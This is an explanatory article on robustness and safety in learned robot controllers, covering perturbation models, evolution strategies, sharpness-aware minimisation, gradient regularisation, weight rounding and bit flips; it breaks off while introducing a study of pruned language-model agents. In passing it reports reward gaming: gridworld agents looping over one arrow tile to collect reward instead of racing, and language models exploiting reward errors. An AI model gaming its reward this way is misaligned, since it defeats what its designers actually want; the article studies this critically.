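# Robustness and Safety in Learned Control Policies

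## What robustness and safety mean for a learned controller

A learned controller is a program that steers a machine by a rule it learned in training rather than one an engineer wrote. Such programs balance humanoid robots, fly small drones and move robot arms. A controller is robust if it keeps working when something changes, for example when a joint wears, a floor is wet, a sensor reads slightly off, or someone rounds the program's stored numbers to save memory. It is safe if it avoids harm. Robustness brings safety in some cases, since a machine that rarely fails has fewer chances to hurt anyone, but not in others. Telling these cases apart requires a few definitions.

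### A walking robot as a decision process

In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motor-driven joints. The controller follows a velocity command, which specifies forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. Many times a second, a controller of this kind takes in sensor readings such as joint angles and body tilt (the observation) and sends a command to every motor (the action). The policy is the function that maps observation to action.

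In current robots, the policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network that ran on a physical humanoid in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, so the connections between those layers alone have 163,840 weights.

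Reinforcement learning finds the weights by trial and error. After each step the simulator computes a reward, a single number scoring that step. *CoRe-MoE* (2026), another humanoid project, gives up to 2.0 for matching the commanded velocity and 3.0 for every step on which the robot is still "alive". It subtracts three times a squared measure of tilt, and a small amount for jerky changes of action. A robot could collect the 3.0 by standing still, which is presumably why the reward also subtracts 0.5 when the robot is commanded to move but hardly does. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. With the multi-gait project's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

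Researchers write this arrangement as a Markov decision process. In the notation of a survey by Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, it consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function r, transition probabilities P, a distribution of starting states μ and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. Training looks for weights θ that maximise the expected return:

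J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

For the walking robot, P is the physics, including masses, friction and motor strength. The engineer sets P in a simulator, but nobody knows it exactly in the real world.

### Where a change can enter

A change can enter this loop through the weights, the observations, the actions, the dynamics P or the reward. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks with modules that disturb all of these except the weights. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) also omits weights from its list of disturbance targets. Interest in weight changes comes from separate research on how training methods search for good networks.

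At each entry point the change may be random or worst-case. A random change δ is drawn from a distribution, and the natural score is the average return over many draws. A worst-case change is the member of an allowed set Δ that does the most damage, so the score is the minimum of J over Δ. An analogy from message transmission in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) fits here. A checksum catches accidental errors on a noisy line but is useless against someone who alters the message and recomputes the checksum to match.

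A network can keep its return under thousands of random changes to its weights and lose it to one chosen change of equal size, because a random change moves the weights very little in any given direction. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the roughly 167,000 weights of a simulated walker. As a vector, this change has a length of about 0.02 × √167,000, or 8.2, but its typical component along any single direction is only 0.02. An adversary limited to the same length could put all 8.2 into the most damaging direction, about 400 times as much.

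Sensor noise and delay corrupt observations. Gu and colleagues model random errors by adding Gaussian or uniform noise to the state, and adversarial errors by replacing the state with a false one from a fixed neighbourhood of the true state. If errors in the G1's tilt reading vary randomly around the true value, they largely cancel over a few steps, but errors of the same size add up if they are always in the direction that makes the robot lean further.

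*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two ways to model disturbed actions, both proposed by Tessler and colleagues. In the first, a disturbed action replaces the policy's chosen action with a fixed probability. In the second, the motors receive a blend of the two actions. The effect depends on the source of the disturbance, which may be a jittery motor that produces random errors or an adversary that applies the torque most likely to topple the robot.

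Of the places where a disturbance can enter, robot builders worry most about the dynamics. The training ranges for a G1 in *CAP* (2026) include a torso payload from −5 to +5 kg, ground friction from 0 to 1.25, delays of up to 15 milliseconds, and a push of up to 0.75 metres per second along each horizontal axis every 16 seconds. Random draws from these ranges seldom combine the heaviest load, the slipperiest floor and the longest delay, but an adversary will choose that combination if it is the worst one. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes adversaries that fix the physical parameters for a whole episode and stronger ones that apply forces at each step according to the current state. The stronger kind can time its push for when the robot is standing on one leg. Disturbances also compound, because a misplaced foot leads to a posture that training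 rarely covered, and the next step starts from there. If an attack is so strong that no policy could do the task, training against it achieves nothing.

A faulty reward harms a policy only during training, by shifting its weights toward the wrong values, because a policy with frozen weights does not use the reward. Random errors around the true reward tend to average out over many episodes. For adversarially chosen errors, *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) shows theoretically that adding a regulariser to the training objective, such as a term that favours varied actions, yields exactly the policy that would maximise return against a worst-case reward.

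### What a robustness claim has to state

*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) breaks robustness into four parts: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of changes that count, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. A system is robust if, for every change in the domain, the target moves by no more than the tolerance. To be testable, a claim that a controller is robust must therefore name the perturbation set, the size of the changes in it, and the measure of performance.

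Whether a controller counts as robust can depend on the range of variation considered. *CAP* varied the torso's load by up to 5 kg in either direction, while the multi-gait project varied the base mass from −2 to +5 kg. Both trained for changes in mass, but only *CAP*'s range covers a robot 4 kg lighter than its model.

The choice of measure matters just as much. Lehman and colleagues scored a policy by making 1,000 randomly perturbed copies, averaging each copy's return over 100 trials, and dividing the median of those averages by the return of the unperturbed policy. A score of 0.5 means that the median copy does half as well as the original. This score is sensible for comparing training methods, but it doesn't show how badly the worst copies do, which is what someone would need to know before standing next to the robot. If 499 of the 1,000 copies fell over immediately and the rest walked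 normally, the score would still be close to 1.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes robust control, a classical approach, as guaranteeing stability for every disturbance within bounds the engineer specifies in advance, though largely for linear systems. Learned policies seldom come with such a proof, so claims about their robustness usually rest on sampled disturbances. With either approach, a controller designed to handle a wider set of disturbances may lose some nominal performance, meaning its performance when there are no disturbances.

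### Reliability, safety and security

A controller is reliable if it does its task, safe if it avoids harm, and secure if it avoids harm even when someone is trying to cause it. A G1 that falls over in an empty laboratory is unreliable, but on that occasion it is still safe. A controller can also be reliable and unsafe, for example if it holds the G1 at its commanded speed through a doorway where a child is standing. A G1 that never falls or collides but accepts velocity commands from any radio in range is not secure, because an attacker who found the frequency could use the robot to cause harm.

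Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, using safety for accidents and security for attacks. Some safety engineers instead count every loss as a safety matter, whatever its cause, because the best protection is often the same. A mechanical stop on a joint, for example, works equally well against a software bug and an intruder. Definitions of AI safety also vary. Most of those quoted in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) focus on preventing harm, but the one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, also requires systems to work "reliably", which makes task performance part of safety. A worst-case test is not necessarily a security test, since an engineer may run one to learn how bad the outcome could be through bad luck alone.

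### Robustness problems and specification problems

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) draws a second distinction, which cuts across these, between robustness problems and specification problems. It presents a set of small chessboard-like worlds, each with two scoring functions. The agent, meaning the policy together with the algorithm that trains it, receives the reward R. A performance function R\*, hidden from the agent, records what the designers actually want. In a robustness problem, R and R\* are identical, so the goal is right, but something makes it hard to reach. In a specification problem, R and R\* differ.

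Their lava world is a robustness problem. The agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and in the test the bridge has moved by one cell. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step. After a million training steps, two standard learning algorithms averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the test. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. The boat race is a specification problem. The designers want the agent to complete laps, but the reward is 3 points for each clockwise entry onto an arrow tile, so the agents learned to collect high reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow without going around the track.

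The split is imperfect. Leike and colleagues classify "safe exploration" as a robustness problem, although the island world that represents it has a separate safety constraint, the distance to the water. Both algorithms ignored this constraint and stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning to get a good return. Omitting a limit from the reward looks more like a specification problem than a robustness problem.

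### The question left open in 2018

Lehman and colleagues studied evolution strategies, a training method that scores many randomly perturbed copies of a network and moves the weights towards the better ones. They found that walkers trained this way kept more of their return when noise was added to their weights than walkers trained with two other methods. They suggested that policies whose neighbours in weight space also perform well might tolerate "domain noise", meaning randomness in the task itself, and might hold up against new opponents when policies train by competing with one another. They acknowledged that they had tested neither idea.

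A link is plausible because changing the weights changes the actions, so a policy that keeps its return under many weight changes must also keep it under the resulting action changes. Lee and Yoon formalized this as a theorem in 2025, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates it. If the return falls by at most a fixed amount for every weight change up to length ε, the same bound holds for action changes up to a size that is at most about ε times the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix that records how strongly the actions respond to the weights. However, the theorem requires the bound to hold for every weight change in that range, while the 2018 experiment sampled changes at random. The theorem also doesn't cover changes in friction or payload. A slippery floor alters what an action does, and there may be no small weight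 change that has the same effect.

### Safety property or performance property

Those who count robustness as part of safety do so because deployment always differs from training. Gu and colleagues write that policies from idealised training environments often "fail catastrophically" in the real world. Even careful work shows a gap between simulation and hardware. The training method of Choi and colleagues cut the energy used in forward walking by 6.8 to 15.2 per cent in simulation. On the physical G1, without human motion data, the reduction was 4.5 per cent, which was within the variation between trials. The same kind of mismatch can bring a heavy machine down on someone's foot. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez list consistent performance under varied conditions as one of four meanings researchers give to "safe" reinforcement learning.

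The opposing argument is that robustness protects whatever the policy already does. A boat that keeps going back and forth over one arrow tile is no better for doing the same in a crosswind. The same list also includes agreement with the true objective, and the two authors hold that no agent is safe without it, however good its algorithm. Leike and colleagues add that a more robust agent collects more reward, so ordinary training already pushes towards robustness, whereas a faulty reward gives no incentive to correct it. They conclude that specification problems probably deserve higher priority.

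The point about incentives is weaker than it looks, because training rewards a policy only for tolerating changes that occur during training. The bridge never moved while the lava-world agents were training, and their reward gave them no reason to stay farther from the lava. The point about objectives is harder to answer. Robustness scores measure return, so they reflect safety only when the harm in question also lowers return. A fall lowers a walking robot's return because the robot stops collecting reward, so learning to stay upright on a wet floor makes it both more reliable and less dangerous. Hitting a bystander may not lower the return if the reward has no term for bystanders, and the same balance that prevents falls would then let the robot keep walking into people.

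## Training methods that favour weights tolerant of change

An evolution strategy scores altered copies of a network during training, which also tests how changing the weights affects the return. Networks trained this way can therefore become tolerant of such changes, even though this is not an explicit goal of the training.

### One update, step by step

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, described the version of the method that most later work on weight robustness examines. Starting from weights θ, one update goes as follows:

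1. Draw n random vectors ε₁, …, εₙ, each containing one standard normal number per weight.
2. Run an episode with each altered network θ + σεᵢ and record its return Fᵢ. The number σ sets the size of the alterations.
3. Replace θ by θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σᵢ Fᵢεᵢ, where α is the learning rate.

Suppose a network has a single weight, σ = 0.1, and the two draws are +1 and −1. If the copy with the raised weight gets a return of 12 and the copy with the lowered weight gets 8, the sum of each return times its draw is 12 − 8 = 4. Dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives 20, so with a learning rate of 0.001 the weight rises by 0.02. In a large network, the same n returns are used to update every weight at once. A weight goes up if the copies in which it was higher tended to score better.

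Salimans and colleagues refined the method by drawing the alterations in mirrored pairs, ε and −ε, to reduce noise, and by replacing returns with ranks so that one outlier could not dominate an update. They also shrank all the weights slightly during training, because alterations of a fixed size have little effect when the weights are very large. They saw no benefit from adjusting σ, so they kept it fixed. Computers that share their random seeds need to exchange only the returns, and with 1,440 parallel workers the method solved a simulated humanoid walking task in under ten minutes.

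Policy-gradient methods, the main alternative, also need randomness to explore, but they apply it to the actions. The weights stay fixed throughout an episode, and the policy chooses each action partly at random.

### Why averaging over a cloud penalises curvature

If J(θ) is the expected return of a single network, the update above climbs, on average, a different function:

J_σ(θ) = E[ J(θ + σε) ], with ε drawn from N(0, I)

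This is the expected return over a Gaussian cloud of networks centred on θ. Since σ is fixed, the cloud cannot shrink to fit a narrow peak. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), a large-scale version of the method, still uses this kind of cloud.

A Taylor expansion shows how J_σ differs from J. For a small alteration,

J(θ + σε) ≈ J(θ) + σ εᵀ∇J(θ) + (σ²/2) εᵀHε

where ∇J is the gradient, the list of slopes along each weight, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how fast those slopes change. Now average over ε. The middle term vanishes, because each component of ε is positive as often as negative. In the last term, the product of two different components averages to zero and the square of one component averages to one, so only the diagonal entries of H survive. Their sum is the trace of H:

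J_σ(θ) ≈ J(θ) + (σ²/2) tr(H)

At a peak the return curves downwards, so the trace is negative and the second term is a penalty, which is larger for sharper peaks.

Suppose a single weight has two good settings, a sharp peak with height 10 and curvature −400 and a broad peak with height 9 and curvature −20. Averaged over the cloud, the sharp peak is worth 10 − 200σ² and the broad one 9 − 10σ². The sharp peak has the higher average at σ = 0.02, 9.92 to about 9.00, but the lower one at σ = 0.1, 8.0 to 8.9. The averages are equal where 190σ² = 1, at σ ≈ 0.073. Real peaks level off away from the top, which slightly reduces the penalty for curvature. For bell-shaped peaks with the same heights and curvatures, the exact averages are equal at σ ≈ 0.079.

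Even a small σ can matter in a large network, because the trace adds up the curvature along every weight. For the simulated walker with about 167,000 weights and σ = 0.02, the penalty is about 33 times the average curvature per weight. An average curvature of −18 would lower the walker's return by about 600 points, or a tenth.

In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula for methods that use only function values. Their penalty has the opposite sign because they wrote the formula for a loss. In one test, they looked for two vectors whose product is 1. If the vectors were plain numbers, 10 × 0.1 and 1 × 1 would be equally good solutions, but the trace would be about 100 for the first and 2 for the second. Ordinary gradient descent left the trace almost unchanged. Random alterations of size 0.1 reduced it, but vanishingly small ones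 did not. Larger alterations flattened the solution more but led to a larger error in the loss.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that such methods reach the flattest of the optimal solutions if the loss is smooth and convex, meaning it has a single basin. The return of a neural policy doesn't meet these conditions, so the guarantee doesn't apply to robots. The expansion requires only that the return has second derivatives. These may not exist where a tiny change in the weights makes a robot trip, but the average over the cloud remains smooth there.

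### What happens at the centre of the cloud

Lehman and colleagues illustrated the difference between the two objectives with landscapes of only two weights, where the search's path is visible. They compared an evolution strategy with finite differences, which measures the slope at a single point using tiny steps.

Their "Donut" is a smooth hill with a small hole of zero fitness in place of its top (fitness here means return). With σ = 0.002, the evolution strategy settled along the edge of the hole, much as finite differences did. With σ = 0.04, it moved outwards until the tail of its cloud avoided the hole. With σ = 0.16, it centred the cloud in the middle of the hole, where fitness is lowest, because enough of the cloud then lay on the high ring around the hole to maximise average fitness. The Taylor approximation could not have predicted this, since the floor of the hole is flat and the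 curvature term there is zero.

For a real controller, an engineer normally deploys one network, the centre of the cloud, but training optimised the average over the cloud. In high dimensions, training rarely tests networks near the centre. For the simulated walker, almost every copy lies about 8.2 from the centre, so the copies form a thin shell with almost no tested copies inside it. To deploy exactly what training optimised, the engineer would have to use a randomly altered copy.

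Usually this does no harm, because at an ordinary smooth peak the centre does better than its neighbours. But an engineer has to measure the centre's return separately, because it can't be inferred from the average return during training. The danger is greater for methods that average a widely scattered population. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026), a genetic algorithm learned to drive an underpowered car up a hill. In half the runs, the best member of its population reached the flag but the average of the population never did.

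A wide cloud of samples can help or hinder the search, depending on the fitness landscape. On "Narrowing Path", where fitness rises along a ridge that gets steadily thinner, an evolution strategy with σ = 0.12 stopped early because too many of its samples fell off the sides. Finite differences followed the ridge to the end. On "Fleeting Peaks", a slope interrupted by small local peaks, the evolution strategy passed the small peaks and reached the highest point with σ = 0.16, but got stuck on the first peak with σ = 0.002.

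A wide cloud could also cross a band of zero fitness when fitness was higher beyond it, and it stayed where it was when fitness was not. Finite differences with momentum, which keeps a search moving in its recent direction, also crossed the band, but went over the edge into zero fitness even when there was no higher fitness to reach.

### The Humanoid experiment

To test whether the same tendency holds for real policies, Lehman and colleagues used three methods to train a simulated humanoid to walk. All three used the same network, with two hidden layers of 256 units.

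The genetic algorithm served as a control. It alters weights with the same kind of random noise as the evolution strategy, but it keeps the best 5 per cent of its 12,501 networks. Each network is selected on its own score, regardless of how networks with similar weights would have scored. The other comparison was TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy may change in one update. It doesn't alter weights at random.

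To keep differences in skill from distorting the comparison, the team chose policies with a return near 6,000, the usual standard for a competent gait. The evolution strategy needed 100 updates of 10,000 episodes each to reach that return, and the genetic algorithm needed 1,000 generations and about 62.5 million episodes. The team trained ten models independently with each method. They scored each model's robustness as described earlier, by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight in 1,000 copies and dividing the copies' median return by the original's return.

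The evolution strategy scored significantly higher than both other methods (p < 0.01), and TRPO scored significantly higher than the genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm scored lower than TRPO even when its copies received only the noise it had trained with, 0.00224, about a ninth as much as the other methods' copies received.

Random mutation alone did not produce the robustness, so the contrast between the two evolutionary methods is good evidence that averaging does. TRPO came second, which shows that a method can gain some of this robustness without randomly perturbing weights. Lehman and colleagues left the reason open. TRPO's random actions may have a similar effect, because changed weights can only affect the return by changing the actions, and TRPO's training already included many slightly wrong actions.

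Two features of the test favoured the evolution strategy. First, the test used the same noise as its training, so the result shows that it learned to tolerate that noise. Second, every weight received noise of the same absolute size, which disturbs a network with large weights proportionally less than one with small weights, and the score does not correct for this.

### Atari agents and the opposite expectation

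In the same year, two of the same researchers, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, ran a similar test on video games with other colleagues and did not find the pattern. Their paper, *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018), collected agents trained by seven algorithms. The researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the agents' weights and recorded how far the scores fell, using 13 games and three training runs per algorithm.

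The two policy-gradient algorithms, A2C and IMPALA, were relatively more robust than the others, but there was no clear trend. The evolutionary agents had been expected to be the most robust because they had trained under weight noise.

Such and colleagues altered only the convolutional layers, the early layers that pick out patterns in the image, because the later layers differed between algorithms. The later layers hold most of the weights, and the evolution strategy had trained with noise in every weight. Unlike the Humanoid experiment, the comparison also did not match the agents by skill. Noise may harm an agent that plays crudely less than one that relies on precise timing, or the crude agent may already be close to failing. With three runs per algorithm, the result is weak evidence for policy gradients, but it counts against the idea that evolution strategies always produce the most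 tolerant networks.

### Neighbourhood widths in 2026

Nisioti and colleagues made the most extensive measurements in October 2026. They trained policies on sequences of twenty tasks, changing the physics, the sensor readings or the meaning of the actions from one task to the next. They compared evolution strategies and genetic algorithms with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient method) and several of its variants.

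The neighbourhood width of a trained network is the distance its weights can be moved in random directions before half the altered copies no longer solve the task. The measurement used 64 directions, and a copy counted as solving the task if it achieved at least half of the best method's gain over an untrained network.

They scaled the noise to the norm, or overall size, of each layer's weights, handling connection weights and biases separately. They did this because most of their networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. Noise of a fixed size would give different results before and after this change, but scaled noise gives the same result, so the measure depends on what the network computes and not on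 how its weights are scaled.

In each of thirteen settings with ReLU networks, the evolution strategy's neighbourhoods were wider than PPO's, with a median ratio of 3.9. By task, the average ratio ranged from 2.7 for the underpowered car to 34 for balancing a pole on a cart. Other cut-off points, including ones based on Lehman and colleagues' median score, gave median ratios between 2.2 and 5.7.

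Nisioti and colleagues repeated the test along the direction in which PPO's own training had moved the weights, because random directions are the moves an evolution strategy makes and might therefore be unfair to PPO. PPO's neighbourhood was no wider in that direction.

The genetic algorithm's run on the car task was an unplanned test of the mechanism. The variant used there shrank its mutations whenever the population's average fell behind. In the second half of training, the mutations were down to 0.00001, so selection no longer tested the network against noticeable noise, and the network's neighbourhoods were about a third as wide as PPO's.

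The results were less striking for networks with tanh units, which flatten out at high and low inputs and can't be rescaled in this way. The team added noise of the same size to every weight, as in the Humanoid experiment, and measured how much the actions changed on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. By this measure, the evolution strategy's solutions were 1.3 to 1.8 times as wide as PPO's with noise of 0.03, and at most 1.35 times as wide with noise of 0.1.

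On Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles that the policy sees as images, the advantage in return disappeared. With noise of 0.02, the evolution strategy's copies failed levels that the original policy had solved 6 per cent of the time, and PPO's copies 7 per cent. With noise of 0.04, the rates were 23 and 20 per cent. This tie depends on adding noise of the same absolute size to both methods' weights, although PPO's were about 26 times smaller. Noise of 0.02 is about 17 per cent of a typical PPO weight and less than 1 per cent of a typical weight from the evolution strategy.

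| | Humanoid, 2018 | Atari, 2018 | ReLU tasks, 2026 | Kinetix, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Two tanh layers, about 167,000 weights | Convolutional, image input | 371 to 7,758 weights | Convolutional and tanh layers, about 1.1 million weights, image input |
| Noise | Same size for every weight | Convolutional weights only | Scaled to each layer's norm | Same size for every weight |
| Measure | Median copy's return as a share of the original's | Fall in game score | Distance at which half the copies fail | Share of copies that lose a solved level |
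| Outcome | Evolution strategy, then TRPO, then genetic algorithm | No clear trend, policy gradients somewhat ahead | Evolution strategy 3.9 times as wide as PPO (median) | Evolution strategy level with PPO, genetic algorithm behind |

These differences make it hard to say that any of the results contradict each other. A median score can be high even when some copies fail, and a ranking under noise of equal size can change once the noise is scaled to the weights. The right scale depends on the change an engineer expects. For example, rounding a network's weights to fewer bits usually produces errors in proportion to the largest weights in a layer, so it is closer to scaled noise.

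The two cases without a clear advantage for evolution strategies are the ones with large convolutional networks and rich image input. This may be a coincidence, since nobody has varied network size and input while holding the noise and the measure constant. For now, the evidence for the mechanism is strongest in small networks and in walkers like the Humanoid.

Raising σ to gain robustness can prevent learning. When Nisioti and colleagues made the cloud ten times wider than their standard setting, learning collapsed on every task, and with much narrower clouds it failed on most. On HalfCheetah, the policy-gradient methods reached higher returns than the evolution strategy even when the task never changed. Nisioti and colleagues attribute this to finely tuned solutions, which are narrow peaks that gradient steps can climb but a cloud smooths away, as on the Narrowing Path.

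### Sharpness-aware minimisation

A method that follows gradients can seek flat regions too, without evaluating a whole cloud of networks. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed choosing the weights whose worst neighbour within a distance ρ has the lowest loss. Finding the true worst neighbour at every update would take too long, so sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) approximates it in four steps:

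1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. Move a distance ρ along that gradient, to the nearby point where the loss should be about as bad as it gets.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Go back to the original weights and take the training step with this new gradient.

Each SAM update takes two gradient computations instead of one. For a policy, the loss is the negative of the return. *SHAPO* (2026), which adapts SAM to safe exploration, defines the goal as maximising the minimum return over a neighbourhood of policies.

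The two peaks from before show why SAM tends not to settle on sharp ones. Suppose the learning rate is 0.002, ρ is 0.05, and training starts 0.01 away from each peak. On the sharp peak, ordinary gradient steps approach the top. SAM computes its gradient 0.06 from the top, where the slope is 24 instead of 4, so it overshoots and ends up bouncing about 0.033 to either side. On the broad peak, SAM bounces by only 0.001. In a network with many weights, this bouncing can carry training out of a sharp region into a flatter one.

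With a single weight, SAM and an evolution strategy penalise the same curvature, but with many weights they can favour different peaks. For example, a network of 100 weights might have two equally high peaks. Peak A has curvature −400 in one direction and is flat in the other 99, while peak B has curvature −10 in all 100. The trace, which sums the curvature over all directions, is −400 for A and −1,000 for B, so an evolution strategy favours A. The strongest curvature in any direction is −400 for A and −10 for B, so an exact worst-neighbour rule favours B.

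When SAM computes gradients on all the data at once, its approximation behaves much like the exact rule. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) proves that SAM then lowers the curvature in the sharpest direction. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that SAM instead lowers the trace of the Hessian when it uses one example at a time. Reinforcement learning estimates gradients from a limited number of noisy episodes, so a policy trained with SAM probably gets some mixture of the two effects.

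The two methods also move the weights by very different distances. Foret and colleagues found that ρ = 0.05, the length of the whole change to the weights, was a good default. In the Humanoid experiment, the evolution strategy's copies lay about 8.2 from the centre, over 160 times as far, but in random directions, which do much less damage per unit of distance.

Foret and colleagues used SAM to try to improve image classifiers' accuracy on new pictures. On a standard set of small photographs, it cut one network's error from 2.2 to 1.6 per cent, even though they gave ordinary training twice as many passes through the data. Lee and Yoon applied SAM to reinforcement learning in 2025. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) summarises their finding as greater robustness to uncertain actions, states and rewards. In Lee and Yoon's experiments, this included robustness to changed physics.

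### Gradient regularisation

Another way to look for flat regions is to subtract a penalty for steep slopes from the training objective. For a policy, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes the goal as maximising

J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. At first sight this shouldn't work, because the slope is zero at the top of every peak, sharp or broad. But training never sits exactly at the top. At a distance of 0.01 from the sharp peak in the example above, the slope is 4 and its square 16. At the same distance from the broad peak, the slope is 0.2 and its square 0.04. A network that is always slightly off its optimum therefore pays far more for living on the sharp peak.

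Following the penalty exactly would require the Hessian, which is far too large to compute for a neural network. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, avoided it with the same device as SAM. They compute one gradient g₁ at the current weights and another, g₂, a small distance r further along g₁. The difference between them shows how fast the slope is changing in that direction. Their training step uses the blend

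(1 − w)·g₁ + w·g₂, with w = λ/r

where λ is the strength of their penalty, which applies to the length of the gradient and not to its square. Setting w to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives SAM. SAM is thus gradient regularisation with the strength of the penalty tied to the distance of the trial move. Untying them helped somewhat in image classification: one network's error fell from 3.53 per cent with ordinary training to 2.78 with SAM and 2.52 with a separately tuned penalty. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) links the squared penalty to a variant of SAM that doesn't fix the length of the trial move, and which works equally well.

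Noise in the gradient estimate complicates the penalty more for policies than for image classifiers. The squared length of an estimated gradient is, on average, the true squared length plus the variance of the estimate. With few episodes per update, much of the penalty may therefore come from noise, and training can lower it by making the policy's returns less variable as well as by finding flatter regions of the objective. So far the penalty's best-known use on policies is in language models, where it discourages them from exploiting errors in the reward.

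## Which failures tolerance of weight changes prevents

Some failures of a deployed controller come from changes to its weights. Engineers round the weights to fit them onto a small chip, memory faults corrupt them, and retraining for a new job overwrites them. Weight robustness should help directly in these cases, provided the change resembles the ones the policy can tolerate. It is harder to say whether it also helps against disturbed motors or altered physics, because those leave the weights unchanged.

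### Rounding to fewer bits

Rounding a weight from the usual 32 bits to 8 cuts its memory to a quarter and lets a cheap processor work with whole numbers. *QuaRL* (2019) tested rounded policies on Atari games and simulated control tasks, using three training algorithms. At 8 bits, policies trained with the rounding included earned returns broadly as good as at full precision, and did better than policies rounded after training. *QuaRL* also ran rounded policies for aerial robots on a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer.

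Later work needed far fewer bits. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, trained policies for five simulated robots with the rounding switched on throughout. With b bits, their method stores a weight w as the whole number nearest to

(w / s) · 2^(b−1)

where s is the largest absolute weight in the same matrix. At 8 bits the whole numbers run from −128 to 127, so neighbouring values are s/128 apart and rounding moves almost every weight by at most s/256. At 2 bits only the values −s, −s/2, 0 and s/2 remain.

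Two bits per weight were enough to match full precision on the simulated robots Walker2d, Ant and Hopper, and three were enough on Humanoid and HalfCheetah. A match meant that the average return over ten training runs was within one standard deviation of the full-precision average. The sensor readings usually needed more precision than the weights. HalfCheetah needed only 3 bits per weight but 8 bits per reading, probably because a policy cannot distinguish two postures whose readings round to the same values.

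These policies were trained with the rounding, so they show that training can build in tolerance to a change the engineer knows in advance, but not that a policy trained without it would tolerate the same rounding.

Kresse and Lampert also added random noise, which was absent from training, to the sensor readings. At higher noise levels, the rounded policies did as well as the full-precision ones or better. They propose that small noise either disappears in the rounding or pushes a reading to the next level, and that the policy had already learned to stay stable across neighbouring levels. This would be an effect of rounding the inputs rather than the weights. Most of the rounded networks were also smaller than the ones they were compared with, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

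### Flipped bits

Memory returns wrong bits more often when a designer lowers the chip's voltage to save energy. *BERRY* (2023) tested this on a simulated drone that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The success rate fell below 85 per cent once more than 0.01 per cent of the bits were wrong, which happened at about 80 per cent of the lowest error-free voltage. The drone also flew for longer and used more energy in total, despite the lower voltage.

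Even an error rate of 0.01 per cent can be harmful, because a single flipped bit can change a weight greatly. In the 8-bit format above, the top bit stands for 128 steps. Flipping it changes the weight by s, the size of the largest weight in the matrix. This change is 256 times the usual worst rounding error. A network with 100,000 such weights has 800,000 bits, so an error rate of 0.01 per cent flips about 80 of them, including about ten top bits. The change can be much larger in the ordinary 32-bit format, where flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.05 into a number with 38 digits.

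Gaussian noise rarely changes any single weight as much as a bit flipped by a memory fault can. Across all 1,000 altered copies in the 2018 Humanoid experiment, the largest change to any one weight would be about 0.12. If the largest weight in a matrix is 1, flipping a weight's top bit changes it by 1. That is much less than the distance of 8.2 between each copy and the original, but the whole change falls on one weight. A high score under Gaussian noise is therefore weak evidence that a policy tolerates memory faults.

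Training can include these faults too. *BERRY* flipped random bits during training, and the resulting policies were more robust across voltages and chips. Training on the drone's own chip, with that chip's error pattern, allowed even lower voltages.

### A test on pruned language agents

The most direct comparison of flatness-seeking methods under this kind of damage comes from language models trained to act. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on two tasks, shopping in a simulated online store (WebShop) and doing household chores described in text (ALFWorld). They then damaged the trained networks by pruning the 20 per cent of channels in the feed-forward layers that seemed least important and by rounding the weights to 6 bits.

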